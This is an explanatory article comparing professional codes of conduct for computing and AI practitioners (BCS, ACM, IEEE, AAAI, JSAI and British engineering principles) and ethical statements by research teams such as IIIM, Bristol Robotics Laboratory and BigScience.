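# Professional codes of conduct and research-team ethical statements in AI and robotics

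## What a code of conduct is and whom it binds

A professional code of conduct, which some bodies call a code of ethics, is a written set of duties that the members of a professional body accept and that the body can discipline them for breaching. Three associations have some of the best-known codes for people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots: BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (the business name of the British Computer Society); the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM); and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their codes cover the public interest, the rights of people whom the work affects, competence, and honest criticism. Some laboratories, projects and research collaborations have also written team statements, which set out their own ethical commitments.

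A professional code of conduct binds the members of the organization that issues it, and most people who write software are not members of such an organization. This limit underlies the disagreement about how much codes achieve. Some supporters think codes work through sanctions, others think they help a conscientious person facing a hard decision, and critics doubt that either does much against an employer's wishes.

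### Joining a professional body

A professional body is an association that admits practitioners of an occupation and sets standards for them. Unlike a trade association, its members are individual people. IEEE, for example, explains that a company can subscribe to its publications, but only an individual can join, vote in its elections or hold office. In Britain, a royal charter can add formal recognition. According to BCS's *Our royal charter*, the charter recognises the institute as an independent professional body and allows it to award chartered status to IT professionals.

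The *Bye-laws of the British Computer Society* (2014) require an applicant for the grade of Member to have practical experience with computers and to pass any examinations or other tests the trustees specify. A Fellow needs at least five years of responsible experience and an established reputation, and a student needs a place on a recognised course. The trustees may reject any applicant. Those they admit pay an annual subscription, which BCS set at £187 for a Member and £20 for a student from May 2026.

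The subscription entitles a Member to put the letters MBCS after their name. New members also sign up to the BCS code when they join, and BCS (2022) makes the code's standards a condition of membership, whatever the member's grade, role or country of work. Members must keep their professional knowledge up to date and notify BCS immediately if they learn that another member has breached the code. Someone who belongs to a second professional body cannot use that body's code to weaken BCS's. Under the bye-laws, a member who resigns while BCS is investigating a complaint against them remains a member until the investigation ends.

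The BCS code binds individual members and does not govern "the nature of the business or ethics" of their employers or clients. If a member works for a company that sells face recognition software to shops, BCS can examine whether the member told the truth about the software's error rate, but it cannot rule on whether the company should be in that business.

ACM wrote its code for a much larger audience than its own membership. The preamble, quoted in Fox's *ACM Code of Ethics*, extends to students, "influencers" and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which could be read to include most office workers. But ACM has no authority over people who never joined. Fox reports that organisations and technology companies around the world have adopted the code. Their employees may well have to follow it, but that requirement comes from the employer, who can withdraw it.

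### How a code differs from law, contracts and company principles

A code of conduct applies to a professional body's members, while a law applies to everyone in its jurisdiction. Courts enforce laws with fines, damages or prison, whereas the heaviest penalty BCS names in its code is expulsion. Because membership is voluntary, a professional body can ask for more than a legislature does, and BCS expects its rules to be "higher than those established by the general law". BCS members must also know and obey the legislation that governs their work, so a member who breaks data protection law also breaches the code.

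A code of conduct applies to a member from one job to the next, whereas most of an employment contract ends with the job. The code also includes duties to people other than the employer and employee. BCS calls them third parties, meaning any person or organisation that a member's work might affect, whether or not they know of it. Someone whose loan application an AI system rejects has no contract with the engineer who trained the system, but if that engineer belongs to BCS, the applicant's legitimate rights are the engineer's concern. The code's weakness is that the employer never signed it and may give instructions that conflict with it.

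Company AI principles resemble a code of conduct more than a contract does, since they also consist of general commitments on matters such as safety and fairness. But a company's management writes the principles, decides what they mean and can change them, whereas a BCS member's employer has no such power over the BCS code. In February 2025, for example, Google removed from its AI principles an earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it needed no outside body's consent.

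The researchers who will do the work usually write a team statement themselves. They can therefore be specific about their experiments, their funders and the uses of their machines, while BCS has to write duties that fit a database administrator as well as a roboticist. A team normally lacks an independent committee to hear complaints. If its members ignore their statement, the people best placed to object are colleagues, the host university and outsiders who have read it.

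Professional codes of conduct, which are for people, are also distinct from documents about how AI models should behave, even where the names are similar. Two documents about models are Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) and Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026).

### No licence to build AI

In most countries, people may build AI systems without joining a professional body or reading a code of conduct. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act regulate certain systems and the organisations that supply or use them, but do not require individual engineers to hold a licence.

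To practise in the United Kingdom, a doctor must hold registration and a licence from the General Medical Council, and a doctor whom a tribunal strikes off the register has to stop practising. A programmer whom BCS expels loses the letters after their name but can keep working, unless their employer or clients care about membership. BCS does keep a register of Chartered IT Professionals, which is a mark of standing, but the law does not require registration for the work.

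To explain why computing developed without a licence, Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, points to the United States, where engineers faced a demand to hold a professional licence but the electrical and telephone industries obtained an exception. Müller thinks that this "may have had a far-reaching impact" on computer science, which usually does not regard itself as a branch of engineering or as bound by engineers' ethos. This is a reasonable conjecture about the United States but less convincing as a general explanation. Müller also observes that in many countries a computer science degree is a diploma in engineering, so the field's distance from engineering cannot be the full explanation there.

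### How many people the codes reach

BCS had 69,691 members on 31 August 2025, down from 70,820 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Of these, 13,447 were students, which leaves about 56,000 others. BCS's *Nature of employment*, an analysis of the official Labour Force Survey, puts the number of women in British IT specialist jobs at 441,000 in 2024, or 22% of the total, which implies about 2.0 million specialists. Even if every non-student member held one of those jobs, they would make up less than 3% of the workforce. The true share must be lower, because some members have retired and some work abroad.

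ACM had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role*, which Crick (2026) wrote on being elected the association's Secretary/Treasurer. IEEE is several times larger. Its membership passed 500,000 for the first time in 2025, according to a year-end message from its then president (IEEE, 2025), and it now reports over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. IEEE admits people from across electrical engineering and computing, including power engineers and medical device specialists, and many of them may never work on AI or robots.

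Commercial estimates of the world's software workforce vary a great deal. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) counts 48.4 million developers, but its surveys include amateurs. SlashData's estimate for professionals alone was 36.5 million at the start of 2025, as reported in Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* estimates about 20.8 million professionals for the same year.

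The disagreement hardly matters here. Even if nobody belonged to more than one of the three bodies and every member developed software for a living, their combined membership would be about 706,000, which is 3.4% of JetBrains' count of professionals and 1.9% of SlashData's. Counting other professional bodies would raise the share somewhat, but they would have to be very large for it not to remain small.

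These totals don't show how many AI developers have accepted a code. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts employment in the British AI sector at 86,139 in 2024, but BCS's published membership table sorts members by grade and not by field, so it doesn't show how many of those workers belong. AI workers might join more or less often than other programmers. Employment in the sector grew by a third from 2023 to 2024, but BCS's membership shrank by 1.6% over the following year.

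### How computing acquired its codes

Electrical engineers had a code long before electronic computers existed. Müller dates the first code to 1912, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted its "Principles of Professional Conduct for the Guidance of the Electrical Engineer". That institute merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers in 1963 to form IEEE.

ACM followed in 1966 with its "Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing". The idea met some resistance. According to Müller, early writers on computer ethics tended to moralise, as if they had discovered an area of life that ethicists had missed, and many practitioners replied that they did not need ethics because their technology was neutral and their aims were laudable. The computer scientist Donn Parker kept pressing for professional standards in the following years. In 1968 the physicist Carl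 Friedrich von Weizsäcker, writing about how computers would transform society, went further and called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists.

In 1972 ACM replaced its guidelines with a Code of Professional Conduct, which contained both general principles and disciplinary rules. By the same year BCS had a code of conduct and a separate code of practice, according to BCS's *Who we are*. In June 1983 BCS members voted by 8,468 to 310 to petition for a royal charter, according to Runciman's article for BCS on the charter's fortieth anniversary. The charter followed on 31 July 1984, a date the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry for the society also gives.

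The charter matters for the code's content as well as BCS's standing. Runciman explains that working in the public interest has become a key test for any British body seeking a charter, and BCS's recorded object is to promote computing "for the benefit of the public". A code that protected only members and their clients would be hard to reconcile with that object.

ACM rewrote its code in 1992 as the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct. The new version had 24 short imperatives with explanatory guidelines, and it shifted the emphasis from discipline towards helping individuals decide well. In the late 1990s ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly adopted a code for a single occupation, the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice. It has eight principles, the first of which concerns the public.

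The current ACM code dates from 2018. According to Fox, ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics publicises and interprets the code, plans teaching for members and recommends revisions. BCS's trustees approved the eighth version of its code in June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That version does not mention AI, and its duties cover AI work only because they cover everything a member does in a professional capacity.

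## What the codes require

Version 8 of the BCS code, from June 2022, still appears to be current, since BCS displayed the same clauses on its website in September 2026. Under BCS terms of reference, a working group reviews the code every year and checks it against the ethical principles of Britain's engineering bodies. Those bodies published new principles in February 2026 that mention AI, so a later version of the BCS code may too.

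### The four heads of the BCS code

The code has 21 clauses under four headings: public interest, professional competence and integrity, duty to relevant authority, and duty to the profession. Every clause completes the phrase "You shall", but some duties are stricter than others. Members must reject bribes (clause 2g) but need only "seek to avoid" conflicts of interest with their employer (3b).

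The public interest clauses depend on the phrase "due regard", which BCS does not define. Clause 1a requires members to have due regard for public health, the environment, and other people's privacy, security and wellbeing. British equality law uses the same phrase for a duty it places on public authorities, and judges have read it there as a duty to consider a matter properly, leaving the authority free to decide either way. If BCS takes a similar view, a member who never thought about privacy would breach 1a, but one who studied a privacy risk and reasonably decided to accept it would not.

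The *British Computer Society Code of Conduct* (2001) required regard for "public health, safety and environment", as did the November 2006 version, but the word "safety" does not appear in version 8. The omission probably makes little practical difference, since a robot arm that can injure someone threatens their health and wellbeing, though it is odd in a code that covers people who write control software.

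Clause 1b requires due regard for "the legitimate rights of Third Parties". The definition of third parties is wide enough to include people who will never learn that a system exists, but the duty covers only their "legitimate rights". BCS's examples are the protection of personal data from unlawful disclosure and identity theft, and respect for copyright, patents and other intellectual property. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set without permission may have a right of this kind. It is harder to identify such a right when an illustrator only loses commissions to an image generator. A member's duty to consider that loss would have to come from clause 1a, which refers more vaguely to the "wellbeing of others".

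Members must also avoid discrimination in their professional activities (1c) and promote equal access to IT (1d).

Under the BCS code's section on competence and integrity, members may take on only work within their competence (2a), must not claim competence they lack (2b), and must seek, accept and offer honest criticism of work (2e). Clause 2f forbids injuring other people, or their property, reputation or employment, by "false or malicious or negligent action or inaction". IEEE's similar commitment covers only false or malicious actions, rumours and abuse. Because the BCS clause includes negligence, a member who harms someone by carelessly skipping a test can be in breach without having meant any harm.

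The relevant authority is an employer or client for most members and a university for students. Members must meet the authority's requirements with care and diligence while "exercising your professional judgement at all times" (3a), and these duties will sometimes conflict. The code does not govern employers, so if a company cut testing short, BCS could examine only how the member who ran the tests responded. Members also accept responsibility for the work of people they supervise (3c), so a team leader cannot simply blame a junior colleague for a faulty evaluation.

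The duties to the profession are mostly about reputation and support for colleagues. Members must not do anything that "could bring the profession into disrepute" (4a), and they must uphold the good standing of BCS itself (4c). An engineer who publicly describes a colleague's shoddy work might worry about breaching 4a. BCS has written no exception for truthful criticism, although punishing it would seem to conflict with 2e.

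### The explanatory notes

Several of the most specific instructions are in the explanatory notes in Appendix 1. The code's introduction describes the appendix as "part of this Code of Conduct", but the appendix describes the notes as "for guidance only". BCS can discipline members for breaching the code, but it is unclear whether ignoring the notes would count as a breach.

The appendix defines "Third Parties" and "Relevant Authority", and clauses 1b and 3a mean little without those definitions, so not all of it can be mere guidance. The most sensible reading is probably that a complaint must rest on a numbered clause, and that the notes are evidence of what the clause requires. This reading works well for some notes and badly for others.

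In a note on new kinds of project, BCS says that a member who leads a "first of kind project" must make use of peer review and support "where appropriate". BCS puts this under competence, which makes sense because nobody has experience with a type of system that has never been built, so scrutiny by others has to make up for that. But BCS does not define "first of kind" or specify who decides when review is appropriate. The note also covers only the person leading the project.

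The notes on leadership have less support in the clauses. BCS expects members in leadership positions, especially executives, to help colleagues develop, to encourage them to follow the code, and to "seek to ensure that no one is penalised" for raising concerns. No numbered clause contains that protection. If an executive sidelined an engineer for reporting a fault, the engineer would have to rely on a more general clause, such as the duty to act with integrity and respect in professional relationships (4d).

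Members also have a responsibility to support a colleague, or anyone else to whom they owe a duty of care, who in good faith raises a concern about danger, risk, malpractice or wrongdoing. This wording comes from *Guidance for Institution Codes of Conduct* (Bailey, 2016), which sets out what the Engineering Council, the regulator of the British engineering profession, expects of the codes of institutions it licenses, including BCS. Item 12 would oblige members both to raise such concerns and to support others who do. BCS's note repeats the duty to support others almost word for word but omits the duty to raise concerns. In separate guidance on whistleblowing, the Engineering Council tells engineers to expect their institution's code to include a responsibility to challenge as well as one to support.

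A BCS member who discovers a danger must support a colleague who reports it, but has a weaker duty to report it personally. They must warn whoever has authority over the work and notify BCS if another member has breached the code, but version 8 of the code does not plainly require them to do more.

### Four duties in five codes

Other professional bodies' codes address many of the same topics. ACM (2018) has 25 principles, each with a paragraph or more of guidelines. In January 2019, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a version of the ACM code that keeps the numbering and replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional". IEEE (2020) has ten much shorter commitments, grouped into three articles.

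The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) is for everyone in British engineering, from apprentices to managers. The Engineering Council (2026) describes its five principles as the core of individual institutions' codes. The table gives clause numbers, with IEEE's items counted within each article.

| Code | Public interest | Third-party rights | Competence | Honest criticism |
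|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCS | 1a: due regard for public health, privacy, security, wellbeing and the environment | 1b: due regard for legitimate rights | 2a–2c: work only within competence, claim no more than one has, keep learning | 2e: seek, accept and offer honest criticisms of work |
| ACM | Preamble: public good is "paramount"; 3.1: public good as the central concern | 1.1, 1.2, 1.6: human rights, avoiding harm, privacy | 2.2, 2.6: maintain competence; disclose gaps to the employer or client | 2.4: accept and provide professional review |
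| IEEE | I.1: hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | I.1, II.1–II.3: privacy, fair treatment, no harassment, no malicious injury | I.6: be qualified, or disclose limitations fully | I.5: seek, accept and offer honest criticism of technical work |
| AAAI | Preamble and 3.1: as ACM | 1.1, 1.2, 1.6: as ACM, but with a different test for using personal data | 2.2, 2.6: as ACM | 2.4: as ACM |
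| Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering | Principle 2: health and safety "a leading priority"; work in the public interest | Principles 1 and 2: privacy; rights of individuals and communities | Principle 3: current competence or competent supervision | No direct equivalent; principle 3: test evidence without bias; principle 4: act on well-founded concerns |

The competence duties differ most when a person faces an unfamiliar kind of system, which happens often in AI. BCS members may not take on work beyond their competence. IEEE members may do so after "full disclosure of pertinent limitations", and the British engineering statement allows it under competent supervision. Under ACM's 2.6, a member who lacks the necessary expertise must disclose this, and the employer or client can then allow time to learn, find somebody else or abandon the work. BCS's rule is the strictest as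 written. Applied literally to a six-month-old technique, it might exclude nearly everyone, and BCS may have intended the note on peer review to avoid this.

AAAI changed one of ACM's protections for third parties. ACM members should use personal information only "for legitimate ends and without violating the rights of individuals and groups". AAAI replaced this test with compliance with applicable laws and regulations. A company that collected photographs of faces in a country without a data protection law could pass AAAI's test and fail ACM's. AAAI did keep ACM's guidelines on informed consent and on reusing data for new purposes. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports that Don Gotterbarn, a leader of the ACM revision, said ACM's privacy guidelines intentionally track the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. ACM thus brought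 a strict legal standard into a code for members everywhere.

Only the ACM and AAAI codes have a specific rule for machine learning. Principle 2.5 in both calls for "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. The fifth principle of the British engineering statement covers the long-term effects of technology and names AI, but engineers need to consider the risks only "as far as is reasonably practicable". The IEEE code mentions "intelligent systems" in a commitment to improve public understanding.

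### Where "honest criticism" came from

The phrase was in the IEEE code long before BCS used it. In item 7 of IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990), members agreed to "seek, accept, and offer honest criticism of technical work", to admit and fix their mistakes, and to give other people due credit. This was still item 7 in the code IEEE (2011) issued. In the 2020 revision, IEEE moved it to I.5 and combined it with a previously separate commitment to be honest and realistic about claims and estimates.

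The BCS codes of 2001 and 2006 contained no such duty. They encouraged members to consult a peer when in doubt, which is much weaker because a member can ask for advice without inviting criticism. BCS added clause 2e between November 2006 and June 2022, very probably borrowing from IEEE, since the three verbs come in the same order. Clause 2f, also added after 2006, repeats another phrase from IEEE's 1990 code about injuring others, "their property, reputation, or employment".

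BCS borrowed IEEE's duty on criticism but changed it. The BCS version covers work of any kind, not only technical work, so it also applies to a business case or a marketing claim. But it omits IEEE's commitment to acknowledge and correct errors. A BCS member could listen to a reviewer, change nothing, and still comply with the wording of 2e, although leaving an error uncorrected might well breach the rule against negligence in 2f.

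"Seek" is the most demanding of the three verbs, because it requires members to ask for criticism, not just accept it when it arrives. ACM members should similarly seek review from peers and stakeholders whenever appropriate, and ACM considers review necessary "at all stages" of good professional work. Stakeholders can include people outside the profession who will be affected by the system, and neither BCS nor IEEE mentions them as critics.

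### How much weight the public interest carries

IEEE members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and ACM describes the public good as the paramount consideration. Both rank the public above other interests, while BCS's "due regard" only requires members to take the public properly into account. If a release date conflicts with public safety, an IEEE member should choose safety, while a BCS member has to weigh the risk but could in principle accept a small one.

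The IEEE commitment has become stronger over time. In 1990, members only accepted responsibility for making decisions consistent with public safety, health and welfare. A later ten-item version begins the commitment with the words "hold paramount" instead.

The Australian Computer Society's *ACS Code of Professional Conduct* (2012) has the clearest ranking, giving the public interest precedence over its five other values. Members should protect their immediate stakeholders, such as clients, only as far as their duty to the public allows. They must also tell those stakeholders about any conscientious objection as soon as possible.

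Such a ranking helps when an employer's profits conflict with the public's safety, but it helps less when both sides of an argument appeal to the public interest. The developers of a diagnostic system might all accept that the public comes first and still disagree about whether to release it now, when it could help patients who have no doctor, or after another year of tests.

The ethical statement for British engineers no longer strictly ranks health and safety first. Under the 2017 text, which the Engineering Council reproduced on its website, engineers were to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". The 2026 statement makes health and safety "a leading priority", which allows for other priorities of similar rank. But its opening paragraph puts the safety and wellbeing of people and planet "at the forefront" of engineers' decisions, so the practical effect may be small. The council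 gave no reason for the change in its announcement, which was mostly about the new fifth principle.

The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* was not meant as a set of rules in either its 2017 or its 2026 version. The 2017 version was "neither a Regulation nor a Standard", and engineers were to read it together with their own institution's code. The BCS code for members has weaker wording than the 2017 statement, and the 2026 revision brought the statement closer to it. The Engineering Council's 2016 guidance is firmer than either text, calling for codes that oblige members to "prevent avoidable danger to health or safety".

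### When duties conflict

Under an explanatory note to the BCS code, a member whose considered judgement conflicts with an employer's instructions must "indicate the likely risks and consequences". The note neither requires nor forbids refusing the work or approaching anyone outside the organisation. A member who gave a clear warning and then did as instructed would have satisfied the note, but would still have to obey the law and avoid negligence.

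This rule used to be more prominent. In 2001 it was part of clause 1, under the public interest. By 2006 BCS had moved it to clause 6, under the duty to the relevant authority, and in version 8 it is no longer in a numbered clause. The older clauses required members to work in accordance with both the employer's requirements and "the interests of system users", whereas 3a mentions only the employer's requirements. The current wording is stronger in one respect, because members once had to give their warning if someone overruled them but now must give it whenever the conflict exists, which may be early enough to change the decision.

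The ACM code obliges members to report signs of risk that might result in harm, and if leaders fail to act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'" (1.2). Because misguided reports can also do harm, members should assess the situation carefully before reporting. Principle 2.3 allows members to break a rule, including an employer's policy or even a law, for a compelling ethical reason. They should consider challenging the rule through existing channels first, and must accept responsibility for breaking it. Principle 2.6 makes a member's own ethical judgement the final guide on whether to accept an assignment.

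Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. ACM's code says only that taking a matter outside "may be necessary", which leaves the decision to the member.

Confidentiality produces a harder conflict, because the person who knows about a fault has usually learned of it at work. Clause 3e forbids BCS members to misstate or withhold facts about how well a product, system or service performs, "unless lawfully bound by a duty of confidentiality". The equivalent clause in 2001 and 2006 had no such exception. The exception can excuse silence, but it is hard to see how it could excuse a false statement. For example, a member who has signed a lawful confidentiality agreement may decline to publish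 a model's error rate but may not tell a customer that the rate is lower than it is.

Clause 3d allows members to disclose confidential information only with the relevant authority's permission or "as required by Legislation". British whistleblowing law protects certain disclosures without requiring anyone to make them, so 3d, read literally, would forbid some disclosures that the law protects. BCS can hardly intend this, given its note on supporting whistleblowers, but the text doesn't resolve this conflict.

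Under section 1.7 of the ACM code, members should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". An engineer with proof that a company is hiding a dangerous fault could therefore take it to a regulator, but probably not to a newspaper. IEEE members promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The IEEE code does not mention employers' secrets, so it makes no exception for them, and it does not specify who should receive the disclosure. Engineers therefore have a strong duty to disclose dangers but little practical guidance on how to do it.

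In ACM's worked example of such a conflict, a fictional web host, Rogue Services, shelters criminals who distribute malware and refuses every request to remove them. Security companies and government organisations build a worm to destroy the malicious services. Releasing it would mean entering computers without authorisation, which Principle 2.8 normally forbids, and causing harm on purpose, which Principle 1.2 allows only with an ethical justification. ACM accepts the worm because the services are clearly harmful and other approaches have failed, provided the team confines it to Rogue's systems and takes precautions to protect innocent customers' data. Someone else could apply the same principles and decide that the worm is too likely to escape. Such disagreement is consistent with the code's preamble, which describes the code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

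### The Japanese guidelines

Unlike all these codes, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) require members to warn the public of potential dangers. Under Article 7, members of the society (JSAI) must verify the performance and impact of the AI technologies they have developed and, if they identify a potential danger, effectively communicate a warning "to all of society". A BCS member would warn an employer or client. JSAI also promises in the article that people who discover and report misuse will suffer no loss, but it does not explain how it would keep an employer from dismissing them.

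Article 9 applies to AI itself, which must follow the same guidelines as JSAI's members in order to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Matsuo (2017), who chaired the society's ethics committee, compared the article to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and said it was meant to start a discussion. Matsuo thought the idea would appeal to people in Japan, where cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* have made it easy to imagine machines as members of society. The article is not a technical specification for an AI model, and the other eight articles set out ordinary duties for researchers.

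The English translation of JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (2017) is stricter than the Japanese text. In the English, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", whereas in the Japanese they endeavour to be guided by them. Similarly, members "need to eliminate" threats to human safety under Article 1 of the English version, but only strive to do so in the Japanese.

The softer wording better fits the committee's aims. Matsuo wrote that the guidelines were "not intended to come into practice immediately" and that there was no pressing plan to check manuscripts or research projects against them. The committee wanted a dialogue with the public, and Matsuo quoted with approval a panellist who hoped the guidelines would show that AI researchers were not "mad scientists". The committee notices listed on JSAI's website up to June 2026 include a message about large generative models but no revision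 of the guidelines.

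## What research teams commit themselves to

Some research teams have ruled out a whole field of work for themselves, such as weapons or policing, which none of the five professional codes compared above does. Other teams have agreed on values to guide them while they build a particular model. Two authors have also written principles for research on AI consciousness, which they hoped other organisations would adopt.

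### Refusing military and police work

On 31 August 2015 the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit in Reykjavik that connects academic research with industry, announced that it would take no part in military work. According to IIIM (2015), the policy took several years to prepare and had the support of every employee and board member. The managing director, Kristinn Thórisson, argued that researchers stand "at the threshold of new technology" and should help to prevent the abuse of what they discover. The board argued that military bodies fund much of the world's AI research, which can fuel an arms race, and hoped that more civilian research would reduce the imbalance.

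IIIM last updated *A Civilian A.I. Policy* in April 2025, but the numbered clauses are the same as in its earlier *Ethics Policy*. The institute will not undertake a project intended to injure people or cause them severe distress, to violate their privacy or human rights, to serve an unlawful purpose, or to prepare for violence or war. It also refuses all military funding.

Choosing partners is harder, because many universities do some defence work alongside much other research. Under its "5-15 rule", IIIM will not collaborate with a civilian institution if military funds sponsored 15% or more of that institution's projects over the past five years. IIIM's 2015 announcement was stricter and rejected any organisation "even partially funded by military" sources in the previous five years. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) repeated the stricter version.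 The 5-15 rule also counts projects rather than money, so a university with one large weapons contract and fifty small civilian grants would pass.

IIIM wanted other laboratories to follow. Thórisson told Iceland Review (2015) that people who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive, but the rest of the research community gave little feedback in the first weeks. Ten years later, IIIM still thought its policy might be unique. A laboratory probably gives up less by refusing military funding in Iceland, which has no standing army, than in a country with a large defence research budget.

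Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL), which two English universities run jointly, does not refuse military funding. Its *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* is a team statement despite its name, because no professional body issued it. BRL holds that "good" is subjective and applies four principles to defence work and other contentious research. Under non-lethality, it will not support work "whose purpose is to harm humans for any reason", including work on robotic weapons. Under individual autonomy, it will not oblige members to take part in any particular activity. Mutual respect means that debate is open and nobody is disadvantaged for their choice. Under transparency, BRL asks members to report their research and engagements so that its board can monitor them.

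Because the non-lethality principle refers to a robot's "purpose", a bomb disposal robot for the army would satisfy it. A navigation system for a surveillance drone probably would too, even if somebody later armed the drone. Within that limit, BRL lets each researcher decide whether to work on national defence, whereas IIIM has decided for everyone. A roboticist who considers such work honourable would have to leave IIIM to do it.

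In 2020, during protests in the United States over police killings, a group of robotics researchers published *No Justice, No Robots*, an open letter with a pledge for individuals. About 110 people signed, roughly half of them doctoral students. The signatories refuse to "facilitate the execution or publication" of research in collaboration with state or local police, or with national agencies such as the immigration and border services. They also refuse funding for projects whose express goal is to develop technology for such agencies. Those at universities also promise to petition for an end to ties with police forces that have shown brutality or prejudice.

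The signatories concede that some colleagues do valuable work with the police and that some departments have not been brutal. Their first refusal still covers every department, because they do not trust the police in many of their own communities with robots. Taken literally, this refusal might also cover peer review, and a signatory would decline to review a paper about a search-and-rescue robot because the researchers had tested it with a sheriff's office. The pledge is easier for a professor to keep than for a doctoral student, because a professor can choose not to apply for a grant, while a student usually works on whatever the supervisor's grant pays for and might have to change supervisor. The signatories expect more from legislation than from the pledge, and want state and local governments to obtain informed public consent before acquiring robots.

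### Charters for building a model

BigScience was a research collaboration that trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model, in 2022. Its ethical charter describes a group of more than 900 researchers from 50 countries and lists their main values as inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Members accept accountability individually and as a group, and anyone who disagrees with a value has a right to object "at appropriate times and places".

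*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) explains that the drafters wanted people from different cultures to work together without first agreeing on a single definition of each value. So they borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict. Project participants made decisions by consensus, talking until they had dealt with all major objections. In a few cases they gave up and asked a core organiser to decide.

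Drafting the charter took months of meetings every two weeks. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that getting people to participate took significant effort, and that more joined once there was a first draft to argue about. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached collaborators who had no time for ethical discussions but left less room for nuance. A core group therefore wrote the charter, and many others only had the chance to approve it.

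BigScience put its restrictions on the use of BLOOM in the model's licence, which it describes as informed by the charter. The charter itself does not prohibit any use. The licence contains 13 restrictions (BigScience, 2022). Users may not use the model to harass or impersonate people, to give medical advice, or to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They may not use it to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud. None of the restrictions mentions military use. Anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user in an enforceable agreement.

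The licence thus turns some of the team's values into legal duties for people outside it, which can have unwelcome effects. Clause 5 forbids users to generate text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A researcher objected to this in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread that BigScience opened for comments, saying that it threatened research on linguistic steganography. This research develops ways to hide secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and a label disclosing the text's origin would defeat the purpose. BigScience promised to discuss the matter.

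It is also unclear who would enforce the restrictions. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined a later, general-use version of the licence and wondered how far its drafters meant to pursue unethical users and how far they were just expressing concern. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, found that 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had similar use restrictions. They describe tools for checking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains a restricted model, but detecting what people do with the program is much harder.

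Many developers drop the restrictions. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the transitions from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by relicensing the work under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar drift when developers adapted one model to make another, and inferred that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Both studies cover many licences besides BLOOM's, so they do not show how often BLOOM's users break its terms, but they suggest that a duty to pass restrictions on is weak when nobody checks.

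On 19 May 2022, a team at the company Hugging Face published *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, a charter for a single project on multimodal models, which combine different kinds of data, such as text and images. The company's multimodal learning group led the discussions, and specialists in ethics, data governance and privacy contributed. The charter lists misuses the group wants to prevent, including harassment, harmful false information and careless use of the model in medicine, law, finance or immigration. The group also promises to be transparent, open, fair and "self-critical", to give credit and to avoid hype.

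The team published the charter at the start of the project, with a way to contact its members, so that outsiders could raise criticisms while the team could still change the system. This is close to the codes' duty of honest criticism, and the early timing is a useful addition. The team recognised that its values might conflict, for instance when sharing a dataset would expose private information, and planned to weigh such cases individually.

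### Principles for research on AI consciousness

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for any organisation that does advanced AI research, even if it has no interest in consciousness, because it might create a conscious system by accident. Butlin and Lappas think it may be possible to build conscious AI systems in the near future, and that such systems might suffer in large numbers because they would be easy to copy.

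The first principle is to prioritise research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, to prevent mistreatment. Under the second, organisations should develop conscious systems only if doing so contributes significantly to this research and effective safeguards minimise the risk of suffering. The third is to develop systems gradually and consult outside experts. The fourth favours sharing knowledge, except where it would help irresponsible people build systems they might mistreat. The last is to avoid overconfident claims, and Butlin and Lappas count a chatbot's statement that it could not possibly be conscious as one.

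The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued for a global moratorium on this research. Butlin and Lappas reply that a moratorium would not stop companies from creating conscious systems by accident as they pursue greater capabilities, and that it would prevent researchers from learning how to avoid this. For example, if researchers identified a necessary condition for consciousness, companies could design useful systems that do not meet it. The reply is persuasive if responsible researchers can keep dangerous findings to themselves. Butlin and Lappas believe they can, but offer little evidence.

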